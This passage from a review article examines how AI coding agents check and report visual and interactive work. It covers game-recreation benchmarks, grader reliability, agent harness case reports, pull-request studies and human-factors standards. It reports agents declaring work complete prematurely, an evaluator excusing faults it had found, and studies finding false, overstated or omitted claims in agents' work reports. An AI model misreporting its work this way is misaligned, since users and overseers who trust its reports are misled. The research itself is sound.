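| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.67 | 130 s | 11.8 | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51.83 | 144 s | 6.2 | 6% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 46.24 | 60 s | 5.7 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 26.35 | 21 s | 16.7 | 1% |
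| GLM-5.3-Flash | 23.42 | 29 s | 13.2 | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.71 | 53 s | 12.3 | 8% |

Testing a copy can reveal a crash or a missing button, but it can't reveal that a level is missing if the agent never saw that level in the original. Most lost points were for content the agent had never seen. GPT-6-Astra earned 69.9 per cent of the points in the opening scenarios and 45.7 per cent in the later ones. The four leading models reproduced about 90 per cent of the gameplay they had encountered, but they had encountered at most about a quarter of what the criteria covered. In 691 of the 700 runs, the agent declared its copy finished without having played most of the original.

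Agents also got details wrong in the parts they had built. In Claude Opus 5.5's copy of the cooking game *Hurry Curry!*, a two-ingredient salad earns 15 points instead of 10, and an expired order deducts 5 points instead of 1. A test of the copy would show the score rising after a delivery and falling after a missed order, which looks correct unless the agent compares the numbers with the original.

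The most faithful copy came from a much longer study of the original. Before writing any game code for *Silent Meridian*, a puzzle game with four chapters and two endings, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 314 of its 438 steps studying the original. It played every chapter and took notes on each room and puzzle. It then compared its copy with the original, from the title screen to individual puzzles, and scored 98.65. Overall, however, Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the score and the amount of play, editing or testing after adjusting for game difficulty.

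### Rebuilding websites and phone apps

*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) sets a similar task with 54 websites and Android apps, five of them games or puzzles. Agents explore the original and check their copy using only the rendered screen and pointer and keyboard input. A judging model then operates the copy and grades each hidden requirement as fully working (1 point), partly working (0.5), a placeholder (0.25) or broken (0).

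The experiment compared five systems on 42 of the applications. Kimi K3 did best, with an average of 0.530. It fully reproduced 22.9 per cent of the requirements, but another 24.9 per cent were placeholders or broken. For Claude Opus 4.8, 60.5 per cent were placeholders or broken.

These faults remained after the agents had checked their own work. Kimi K3 averaged 2.1 rounds of revisions after its first review of the copy. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.2, so it usually delivered its first version unchanged. Xu and colleagues do not report what the agents tested in these reviews, so it is unclear how many faulty features the agents tried and wrongly accepted. The agents had probably never seen some of these features in the original. Sampled screenshots showed that Kimi K3 had reached only 37.7 per cent of the required features while exploring the original, and even those averaged 0.598 points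 in its copy.

In *GameReplica*, Claude Opus 4.8's copies of games scored 93.1 out of 100 for appearance but only 67.4 for the rules in their code. Screenshots can therefore mislead an agent that relies on them, because a copy can look very similar to the original even though a third of its rules are missing or wrong.

### What the graders accept and reject

Replay can accept a game that people can't finish. In *GameCraft-Bench*, a demonstration may start just before victory, so its recording can show the final screen even if no player can reach it. The inputs are also timed to a thirtieth of a second, which few players could match. Replay also rejects working games when the demonstration is missing or poor. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's five games without demonstrations all started, so a person could have tried them. GPT-6-Astra's copy of the puzzle game *Hextris* scored zero on six criteria because its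 recordings lacked the necessary evidence.

A model that judges recordings scores them differently from people, even when both have the same evidence. Luo and colleagues had people score recordings of 13 of Kimi K2.6's games. The people gave an average of 22.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 gave 26.0. The model scored content and art about 5 to 6 points higher than the people did, but functional visuals about 6 points lower. The sample is small, and the people watched the games without playing them, so neither they nor the model could notice a delay between pressing a key and seeing the character jump.

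The choice of grading model also changes the score. When Gemini 4 Argon regraded 70 copies from *GameRecreationBench*, its grades matched GPT-6.1-Sol's on 90 per cent of the criteria but averaged 6.4 points higher per game. The ranking of the seven systems stayed the same, so the comparisons between systems are more reliable than the scores, though two models can make the same mistakes.

A judge that operates the program can reject a button that looks right but does nothing. The grader in *GameReplica* instead reads the code to decide whether a copy of a game follows the rules, so it may accept a rule that is in the code but that the player can never trigger. Qiao and colleagues reduce this risk by having a second model review each verdict, but that model also reads the code.

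People can reject a game for reasons that no checklist or recording captures, such as unpleasant controls, but they can also accept a game that can't be finished. Half of the play sessions in *AAAWorld* lasted 73 seconds or less, too short for most players to discover that a game's last level has no exit. The later scenarios in *GameRecreationBench* are more likely to expose that fault.

Players also disagree about quality. In *AAAWorld*, the average of about twelve ratings had a reliability of 0.727, where 1 would mean that averages differed only because the games did. By the standard formula, a single rating would have a reliability of only about 0.18. One player is enough to discover a fault such as reversed steering, but one player's score is a poor guide to how others would rate the game.

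## Case reports: what deployed agents checked and claimed

In a benchmark, the researchers decide what an agent can look at and who grades the result. In ordinary use, the agent often decides how much to check, then writes a report that someone may accept without opening the program. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published detailed accounts of such work, but most come from companies that sell the agents or tools they describe.

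In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described agents that build an application over many sessions. According to the conference site AI Engineer (2026), a first agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests. Claude often marked features complete too early. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Claude would run unit tests, or fetch a page as text with the command `curl`, and fail to notice that the feature did not work for a user.

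Anthropic then connected Claude to Puppeteer, a library for controlling a browser. This exposed more faults, but Claude could not see the browser's own alert boxes. Anthropic found that features relying on these boxes tended to have more bugs.

### A game maker whose characters ignored the keyboard

An agent with a browser still has to judge what it finds. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) reports that Claude tended to praise its own work even when a person would have found it mediocre, especially in design. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found a similar bias in newer models, which preferred their own output to better work by people.

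Rajasekaran, a member of Anthropic's Labs team, therefore gave the judging to a separate agent. The first large trial used Claude Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request for a 2D retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor for drawing the game's small pictures, character behaviours and a mode for playing the result. A single agent built one version, and a team of three agents built the other.

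The single agent's program looked roughly as expected at first, although its panels left most of the window empty. But when Rajasekaran tried to play a game in it, the characters appeared and nothing responded to input. The connection between the characters' definitions and the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed the cause.

Rajasekaran does not say whether the single agent had a browser, ran tests or received any other feedback. The case is therefore evidence that an agent can deliver a game that looks playable and isn't, but we can't tell from it whether the agent lacked the means to discover the problem or failed to use them.

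In the three-agent version, a planner expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, divided into ten stages. A generator wrote the code, and an evaluator used Playwright to click through the running application and test its interface, server and database. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The third stage, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator also scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

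Agreeing on the criteria before writing the code reduces the risk that the generator tests only for what its code already does. But both agents work from the planner's specification, so both can miss something it omits.

The three-agent version cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that Rajasekaran could play. The character could move and jump, though it overlapped the platform it landed on. Rajasekaran then reached a large wall and could not jump past it. A jump calculation can reveal such a wall without anyone playing, but the AI had constructed this level inside the game maker. Testing the level editor once does not cover the levels that people or models later make with it, so the game maker would have to run the calculation on each new level.

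### An evaluator that excused faults

According to Anthropic's report, the evaluator at first found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would not have given, and rewrote its instructions. This took several rounds, and the final evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features.

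Better perception would not stop the evaluator from dismissing faults, because it had already detected them. A harness can reduce the harm by forwarding every fault recorded, whatever the evaluator's verdict. The result is also complicated by the tuning, because Rajasekaran adjusted the evaluator towards one person's judgement and then used the same person's judgement to compare the two game makers.

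When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran simplified the system by dropping the stages and moving the evaluator to the end of the build. He then had it build a music production program that runs in the browser, which took about four hours and cost $124. In its first review, the evaluator praised the design but reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing anything from the microphone, a fault that a screenshot of the button would not have shown.

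Claude could not hear the program's output, which Rajasekaran says made the feedback less effective on musical taste. A script could still check that a recording is not silent, or that a note has the right pitch and length, but neither a script nor this evaluator could judge whether the melody and drums sound good together.

Rajasekaran concludes that a separate evaluator is worth using only when a task exceeds what the current model does reliably alone. For easier tasks, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead with Opus 4.6. This is plausible, but someone has to know what the model can do reliably before leaving the evaluator out, and that changes with each new model.

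### What the comparison leaves open

Besides an evaluator, the three-agent version of the game maker had a planner, design guidance, a longer specification and a far larger budget than the single-agent version. A fairer test would give the single agent the same specification, browser and budget. Rajasekaran later removed components one at a time and kept the planner and evaluator because both still helped, but describes their effects without giving scores.

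Chance could also explain the difference, since Rajasekaran describes only one game maker from each system. If both systems had a 50 per cent chance of producing a playable game, the single agent would fail and the three-agent system would succeed in a quarter of such comparisons, even though neither was better.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, provide a more controlled comparison. Seven coding models built 18 visual and interactive programs, including games, with different kinds of added checking. People then compared each result with one that the same model had built without the addition, and did not know which was which. The net preference is the percentage of comparisons an addition won minus the percentage it lost:

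| Added check | Net preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to run and inspect the result | −3.2 |
| Reminders during the work | −3.2 |
| An early request to recheck the work | +2.7 |
| A separate critic, in four designs | +13.2 to +23.8 |

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus. It worked in a new, separate conversation, although two of the four designs also gave it a record of the coding agent's steps. It ran its own checks on the program and returned its findings for repair. These results support Rajasekaran's view that a separate judge works better than asking an agent to check itself, but they do not show that the gain came from visual inspection. The best design required the critic to inspect the program visually, but the same critic without that requirement still produced a gain of 21.2 points. It may have looked anyway, or found the faults by running and reading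 the code.

On two benchmarks of ordinary coding tasks, the critic raised the total cost by at most 25 per cent. Adding a separate check therefore doesn't have to make a task cost 20 times as much, though Rajasekaran's evaluator worked on much larger programs.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often agents checked their work unprompted. Only 6.2 to 13.6 per cent of file-editing turns were followed by a recognisable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run.

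### Recordings as proof

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product with daily users inside the company, for which Codex wrote every line of code. According to gu-log's *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), the engineers connected Codex to Chrome's developer tools so that it could click through the interface, take screenshots, reproduce bugs and verify fixes.

*Harness Engineering*, a summary of Lopopolo's article, reports that, given a single prompt, an agent can reproduce a bug, record a video of the failure, fix the bug and record a second video of the result. The agent then submits and merges the change, and asks a person only when a decision needs judgement.

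Videos from before and after a fix are much better evidence than a video of the result alone. Suppose a menu closes by itself when the user moves the pointer quickly. A single video of the menu staying open may only mean that the agent moved the pointer slowly. If one video shows the menu closing before the fix and another shows it staying open after the same movement, a viewer can see that the behaviour has changed. The agent still chooses what to record, and the videos do not cover other menus or window sizes. They are also of little use as a safeguard if the agent merges the change before anyone watches them.

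### A rule against unverified rendering claims

P2ER, a digital agency that builds websites, found that its agents sometimes reported a task complete without verifying it. Under the written rule it adopted in response, any claim that a service is available or that a component renders "MUST be empirically verified" before the agent reports it to the user (Chrome for Developers, *How P2ER built a high-trust environment for agentic coding*, 2026).

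The rule lists log output, the development compiler and browser inspection as ways to verify, but it doesn't specify which method each claim needs. An agent could compile a component, report that it renders, and still comply with the rule as written. The rule would be stronger if it required a screenshot for every claim about appearance.

P2ER's daily practice is stricter than the wording. Its agents take screenshots of components and compare them with the designers' pictures. They test the site with real seasonal hotel prices because faults had gone unnoticed with invented test data. They also search the page for the text "MISSING_MESSAGE", which appears where a translation is missing.

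Several agents work at once, each with its own copy of the files and database and its own local web address. The project's rules require each agent to test at its assigned address. Otherwise, an agent could open another agent's page, take a good screenshot and attach it to the wrong change.

To save time, the agents sometimes inject a script that fills in a complicated login form directly. This gets them to the page they want to test, but it weakens the evidence because it skips the steps a customer would take. A separate test has to confirm that people can log in by typing and clicking.

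Chrome for Developers, which promotes its own tool in the article, reports that P2ER now releases changes several times a day instead of once a week and closes most issues within a day. The article does not report how many visual faults reached customers before and after the rule, so readers can't tell from it whether the rule reduced them. People at P2ER still review each change before accepting it.

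### Visual evidence in pull requests

On GitHub, a code-hosting site, agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. The description can include screenshots and recordings. In *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions*, Hao, Tian and colleagues (2026) counted these in 647 projects where people regularly attach them. Agents included at least one image or video in 18.3 per cent of their 7,727 pull requests, while people did so in 13.3 per cent of theirs.

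The agents' figure overstates how often they show their changes. Of the files whose format the researchers could identify, 55.3 per cent were SVG, a format common for badges and logos. When the researchers inspected 100 SVG files from people's pull requests, 98 were badges, icons or other graphics that did not depict the change. They did not inspect the agents' files this way. The figures for agents and people also include changes to servers and documentation, so neither measures how often interface changes come with visual evidence.

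In a sample of people's pull requests, only 15.9 per cent of images and 6.8 per cent of videos showed the program before the change. A picture of a correctly aligned menu can't show that it was misaligned earlier. An agent with a browser could easily capture both states, and Hao and colleagues recommend that agents do so.

The same researchers compared 891 human-written pull requests that had visuals with 1,782 that had none:

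| | With visuals | Without visuals |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about how the interface looks or behaves | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Pull requests with a visual fix after review | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Median time to merge | 18.4 hours | 15.2 hours |

The difference in time to merge is small enough to be due to chance. The other two differences suggest that pictures help reviewers notice visual faults, but the study can't confirm this because the researchers matched the pull requests by project, type and size, not by whether they changed the interface. People are more likely to attach a screenshot to an interface change, which would attract more comments about appearance even without the screenshot.

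Maintainers accept most interface changes that agents write. Khan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents*, found that Android projects merged 88 per cent of agents' interface changes, compared with 71 per cent of all agents' pull requests. On iOS, acceptance did not differ significantly between kinds of change. For Python projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) places interface changes in a middle group for acceptance, with about 60 to 80 per cent merged and the share rising.

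A merge is weak evidence that an interface renders correctly, because a maintainer can merge a change after reading only the code. Khan and colleagues note that acceptance does not measure code quality or the depth of the review. Rejection is also hard to interpret. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8 per cent of agents' pull requests and 91.0 per cent of people's, but most rejections had causes other than faulty code, such as someone else having already made the change. In one case from the Python study, a developer wrote that Codex had done a decent job but that they "had to fix a lot, especially on UI side". The developer closed the pull request because another part was unfinished.

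Reviewers can also mistake a tidy description for thorough checking. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) compared the verification evidence in 1,454 pairs of agent-written and human-written pull requests. They expected agents to leave more work without a matching check, but found the opposite using a method that relied largely on a language model's judgement. The method agreed with human labels only 4 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of evidence, and the two human raters barely agreed with each other. For the one kind of evidence decided by a fixed rule, the difference between agents and humans could be zero after adjusting for linked issues, included tests and size. Dautovi and Wu conclude that such a measure partly reflects how a pull request is presented.

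### How often the reports are wrong

How well an agent checks its work and how honestly it reports the results are separate questions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports, or 37 per cent, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

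Some of these claims were about what a user would see. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the page had a "Load more" button. Another agent's user wanted an error message to appear inside a particular card. The agent edited a similar list on the settings page, then reported that the message would appear in the card.

The researchers also sorted 339 faulty claims from conversations in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69 per cent, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. In 56 claims, it treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. For example, an agent found that a plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a simulated client and assured the user that it would not hang, but it hung when the user tried it. Users needed a median of three more turns to sort out such a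 problem. These proportions are skewed towards errors that users notice, so faulty claims about screens nobody opened may be missing.

Reports of success need more checking than reports of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their logs and delivered files. It found contradictions in nine reports, all from agents that claimed completion, and none in the 21 reports from agents that acknowledged partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

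A narrower measure gives much lower rates. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examined a single flag, "verified", which an agent should set only after a relevant check on the final version of the code. Agents set the flag without such a check in 22 of 510 runs in one condition and 32 of 510 in another (about 4 and 6 per cent). This result is compatible with the 37 per cent that Yang and colleagues found, because a long report contains many claims, any of which can be wrong.

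A report can also mislead by omission. OpenAI disclosed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the problem. If a browser fails to start and the agent writes only that all tests passed, the statement is true, but the user may assume the agent also saw the page.

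Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to catch agents' false claims. It uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the agent's records. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent when the same model was simply asked to look for them. But because it depends on the records, it can't determine whether a page looks right if the agent never took a screenshot. It can only flag the agent's claim as unsupported.

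### Separating what passed, what opened and what nobody saw

*GenXR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for virtual-reality and similar software, ranks the evidence its grader may use. Direct measurements of the required outcome come first, followed by observations made after an action, including images. A message that a click succeeded proves only that the tool carried out the click. The agent's own claims come last and cannot establish the outcome.

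A coding agent can apply the same distinctions in its final report. For the checkout page with the Pay button, it might write four separate entries:

| Entry in the report | Evidence to attach | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed: 42 of 42, in jsdom | Test output from after the last edit | Position, colour and everything else on the screen |
| Page opened: phone size, no errors logged | Browser log, page address and code version | Whether the button is visible or works |
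| Observed: label legible in light mode; a click opened the payment form | Screenshots from before and after the click | Other window sizes and dark mode |
| Not observed: dark mode and desktop size | The reason, such as a browser that failed to start | Whether the page works in either |

A passing check may have tested the wrong version of the code. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version. A tool that follows the release can help. *Four minutes after midnight Codex said the page was live*, from the hosting company Render, describes the company's plugin that lets Codex monitor a deployment as it happens. A healthy deployment still belongs under "page opened" until a person or program has examined the screen.

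An agent could avoid every false claim by listing everything as unobserved, but its report would be useless. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators penalise excessive hedging as well as overstatement. For the plugin, they would have the agent report that start-up took 19 milliseconds with the simulated client and "remains to be checked" in the real application, so the user would know which test to run next.

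## Studies with people and standards: when a human must observe

When an agent lists what it has not observed, its user has to decide which of the remaining checks need a person. A check may need a person because the claim is about people's responses, such as whether players enjoy a game or customers understand a form, or because the agent doesn't perceive something that people do, such as sound or the delay between a tap and its effect. A standard or regulator may also require people to take part.

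Better tools are certain to reduce the need for human observers only where people supply a signal the agent lacks. For example, a microphone can replace a listener whose only job is to confirm that an alarm sounds. Models may also get better at predicting people's responses, but checking their accuracy still requires comparing the predictions with real responses. If a rule requires human observers, better tools don't remove that requirement unless the rule's makers change it.

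### Claims about how people respond

Experts write guidelines partly to predict where users will have trouble, but they miss some problems. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) cites a study by Power and colleagues in which the WCAG 2.0 web accessibility guidelines covered only about half of the problems blind users encountered. A page could therefore meet every guideline and still be hard for a blind person to use.

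According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), medical device manufacturers also cannot anticipate many use errors until they observe people using the device, at least in a simulation. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, users enter a patient's weight in pounds although the device records kilograms. A patient who weighs 150 pounds (68 kilograms) then gets treatment meant for someone who weighs 150 kilograms. A screenshot would not reveal the error, because it would show a legible number in the right field.

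Several groups have tested whether language models can stand in for users. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict the results of 12 first-click studies from real design work, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. In a first-click test, a participant sees a picture of a page, reads a task and clicks where they would start. The model received the same pictures and tasks, a description of the participants and a list of the clickable areas. It needed the list because it could not locate elements accurately by their coordinates.

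GPT-4.1 picked the area that most people had clicked in 71 per cent of the tasks. Its predictions of how the clicks would spread over the page were worse:

| | Real participants | GPT-4.1 predicting the whole group | GPT-4.1 simulating one person at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different areas clicked per task, average | 9.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Tasks where the spread of clicks differed significantly from real participants | | 53% | 96% |

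At the usual threshold for significance, two random groups from the same population would differ by chance on about 5 per cent of the tasks, so 53 per cent is a large failure.

The less popular clicks show where a design misleads people. Suppose 60 of 100 people click Save, 25 click a banner that is not a link, and 15 click elsewhere. A model that predicts 95 clicks on Save gets the most popular choice right, but a designer who relies on it won't learn that the banner confuses one user in four. In the real studies, people did click on banners and labels that GPT rarely chose.

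The model's written comments were also unreliable. Some complained about loading speed, although the test used a still picture. Its ratings were moderately positive whatever the question, while people agreed almost completely on some questions and were sharply divided on others. GPT-5.2 with reasoning spread its clicks over slightly more areas (6.5 per task) but did not match people significantly better. Adding detailed descriptions of the participants did not significantly improve the match either. All three researchers work for UXtweak, whose platform runs such tests with real people, so they have an interest in this result. Both models are older than the current ones.

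A first-click test uses a single picture, so an agent that operates the page might do better. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) had agents explore copies of well-known websites for up to 50 steps and rate their usability from 0 to 100. Some copies had deliberate defects, such as actions that users could not undo. Before special training, the models were at best slightly better than chance at telling these copies from the ordinary ones. The best trained model scored 0.632 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.607 at predicting which of two sites designers preferred. On real sites, the trained agent sometimes failed a login check and reported this as a usability fault, though a customer with an account would have had no trouble.

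Simulated users also tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop. People and simulators brought the same 165 tasks to an AI customer-service agent. An index from 0 to 100 measured how closely the simulators matched people in how they wrote, shared information, asked questions and reacted to errors, as well as in task outcomes and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

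The simulators gave complete information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18 per cent of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, except within the GPT series. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable, based on similar conversations with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

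These were text conversations, but the same habit would weaken a test of a web form. A simulated customer who fills in every field correctly on the first try will not discover that the form loses its contents when someone goes back a page.

According to *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), the AgentA/B system showed that simulated users can detect usability improvements between versions of a page, repeatedly and at scale. The paper also notes that existing approaches lack grounding in data from diverse real participants. A team could reasonably use simulated users to find faults before recruiting people, since a developer can check each reported fault. The developer has no similar way to check a prediction that customers will like the page.

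Whether players will enjoy a game is even harder to predict because they want different things. Researchers measure enjoyment with questionnaires such as the PXI and CORGIS, which cover the controls, the player's feelings and the challenge. *PREFER* (2026) uses such categories to revise games for simulated players with different preferences. A change that suits one of these simulated players may make the game worse for another, so a claim that players will enjoy a game needs to specify which players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* concludes that anyone who claims a test predicts player experience needs human responses to compare it with. In AAAWorld, for example, revisions based on automatic reports raised the checklist score while players' ratings fell.

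### Signals that do not reach the agent

Some checks need a person today only because nobody has connected the agent to the right instrument. One is measuring input delay. A key press passes through the keyboard, the operating system, the game's update loop, the graphics hardware and the display. A script inside the browser can time only the middle of this path, and a headless browser has no display, so it leaves out the display's delay. A camera filming the keyboard and the screen at 240 frames per second can time the whole path. If the character first moves 24 camera frames after the key goes down, the delay is 24/240 of a second, or 100 milliseconds, accurate to about 4 milliseconds.

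Uneven motion is easier to measure because the game can record when it draws each frame. The longest gap between consecutive frames reveals a freeze that the average frame rate can hide. For example, a game that should draw 600 frames in ten seconds but freezes once for a quarter of a second still draws about 585, an average of 58.5 per second instead of 60.

Rajasekaran's evaluator could not listen to sound, but a program can analyse the audio signal before it leaves the computer. The signal may still differ from what the user hears. A small phone speaker barely reproduces a deep bass note, so a warning that relies on one can be present in the file but inaudible on the phone. A microphone next to a real phone would detect this.

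| Signal | What instruments can measure | What remains a question about people |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Time between frames, position in each frame | Whether the camera movement makes players feel sick |
| Input delay | Time from key press to visible change | Whether the controls feel sluggish |
| Sound | Loudness, pitch, timing, distortion | Whether people notice the warning or like the music |
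| Touch | Strength of a vibration, force needed to press a button | Whether the grip is comfortable |
| Device differences | Speed, brightness and colour on real phones | Whether people with ordinary eyesight can read the screen in sunlight |

Instruments are often better than people at the measurements in the middle column. The FDA suggests automatic data capture for interactions that are too subtle, complex or fast for an observer to follow.

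The right-hand column does not shrink in the same way. Two of FDA's hypothetical cases show the difference. In one, users in the next room do not respond to an alarm because it is too quiet or too high-pitched for some of them to hear. A sound meter in that room would measure the alarm's loudness, and a designer could compare the reading with known limits of human hearing. In the other, a user ignores an overheating warning because the device has given so many false alarms. The warning works as designed, so no measurement of the device alone would reveal the problem.

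### How blind programmers check a layout

Blind people who build web pages also work without seeing them, and their methods show how much can be done with other information. *TangibleGrid* (2022) reports interviews with six blind users, one of them a co-author of the paper. All six found that a screen reader, which speaks a page's text aloud, conveyed what was on the screen but not where it was. One could use a screen reader to put content into a page template but would "always have to ask a sighted friend to confirm the result".

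Researchers have since built tools that give blind developers some of the missing information about position. *DesignChecker* lists printed sheets that users read by touch, an adjustable physical grid, a touchscreen display and a screen-reader add-on that gives the size and location of each element. With these, a blind developer can check whether a column is too narrow or a picture is in the wrong place. But the tools don't convey overall visual effects such as clutter, and blind developers still lack feedback on whether a font makes a site look trustworthy.

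A text-only coding agent can measure every rectangle and plain colour on a page, so it has more information than most of these developers. But the interviews suggest that it will need sighted help at a similar point, when it has to judge how things look together rather than where they are. The two studies had six and nine participants, so they are evidence of what some developers do, but not of how many visual faults they miss.

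A human tester does not always need sight, though. A blind person who uses a screen reader every day is better at testing whether a page works well with one than a sighted reviewer who looks at the page.

### What accessibility standards ask of people

Many governments require websites to conform to WCAG, which is published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). According to W3C's *Evaluating Web Accessibility Overview*, no tool alone can determine whether a site conforms, and "knowledgeable human evaluation is required". W3C also warns in *Selecting Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* that tools sometimes produce false or misleading results. W3C therefore does not accept a clean scan alone as evidence for an agent's report that a site is "accessible".

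One reason a human must observe is that some criteria depend on meaning. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) describes automatic browser tests that caught over 1,000 problems on more than 300 pages without a false alarm. The tests could detect missing image descriptions but not incorrect ones, so a photograph of a dog described as "chart of exam results" would pass.

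Estimates of how much automated tools catch range from a tenth to more than half, because they count different things. The figures below come from *InterA11y* (2026), *Flow-A11y* (2026) and *ScreenAudit* (2025), which present new checkers and cite earlier measurements, and from Deque, which sells accessibility testing tools:

| What is counted | Share that automated tools reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
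| WCAG criteria, widely used checkers together | One sixth | *InterA11y* |
| Criteria in WCAG 2.1 at the level most laws use, Deque's analysis | 16 of 50 | Deque |
| Actual WCAG failures on real sites | About 30 to 57% | *Flow-A11y* |
| Types of problem that blind and partially sighted people met on mobile sites and apps | 4 of 40 | *ScreenAudit* |

Deque argues for counting individual failures, because some kinds are far more common than others. Suppose 60 of a site's 100 failures are cases of weak contrast and the other 40 are spread over nine other criteria. A tool that checks only contrast covers one criterion in ten but finds 60 per cent of the failures. Counting failures gives a fair estimate of how much repair work a tool can direct, but a poor one of whether a blind person can use the site, since a single unlabelled button in the checkout can prevent a purchase however many contrast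 faults the tool found.

All but the last row also leave out problems that WCAG doesn't cover. If tools find 30 to 57 per cent of WCAG failures, and WCAG covers about half of the problems blind users run into, the tools would find roughly 15 to 29 per cent of those problems. This estimate is rough because it combines studies of different sites and different versions of WCAG.

Language models will probably raise these shares. A vision-language model can detect that the image described as a chart actually shows a dog, and both *InterA11y* and *ScreenAudit* use language models to find faults that fixed rules miss. Under W3C's position, a knowledgeable person would still have to evaluate the site. That person can be an expert reviewer, so meeting the requirement doesn't show that people with disabilities have tried the site.

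### What the FDA asks of device makers

The FDA goes further in its guidance on medical device interfaces, including screens, by recommending that manufacturers watch intended users operate the device. These recommendations are not legally binding. The final test covers every critical task, meaning one where a mistake could seriously harm someone. It uses the finished interface under realistic conditions, and participants should not think aloud, because people do not do so in normal use.

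The 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a glucose monitor for children, adults and nurses would need at least 45. The manufacturer's employees should not take part except in rare cases, such as a device that only its service staff use.

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), the current version, replaced that text in August. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, lists the changes: new definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of an appendix on reports. None concerns the number of participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA still expects tests with representative users from each group.

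The number 15 comes largely from a 2003 study by Faulkner, who observed 60 people using one piece of software and then drew 100 random samples of each size from the results. On average, samples of five people found 86 per cent of the known problems, but the worst sample found only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 people found 97 per cent on average and 90 per cent at worst.

These shares count only the problems that 60 people revealed, so they leave out rarer ones that none of the 60 encountered. If a fault affects one user in 20 and users are independent, the chance that 15 participants all miss it is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent. The FDA cautions that such formulas rest on unrealistic assumptions, because people differ in how likely they are to encounter a problem. It therefore treats 15 as a practical minimum and uses the test to find the causes of errors, not to measure how often they occur.

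An application to FDA does not need new test results for every change. FDA officials gave several examples in a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A new single-use lancet for drawing blood needs only a written rationale, because it is simple and resembles products already on sale. An implanted pump whose programming unit changes from a monochrome screen to a colour touchscreen with new icons needs a new study with users. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports that for some modified devices a rationale can replace new testing if it includes objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work.

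If a coding agent redesigned the pump's menus, the manufacturer could use its screenshots to find faults before the study. The study would still need human participants, even if a model judged the screenshots perfectly.

### Limits of human observers

People are also unreliable inspectors. In Gao and colleagues' study, 17 people with design experience compared pairs of websites, and their agreement scored only 0.308, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two sites in each pair came from the same model and prompt, so the differences may have been small. But even when one version had a deliberate defect, three of the researchers unanimously judged it less usable for only 75 per cent of the sites they inspected.

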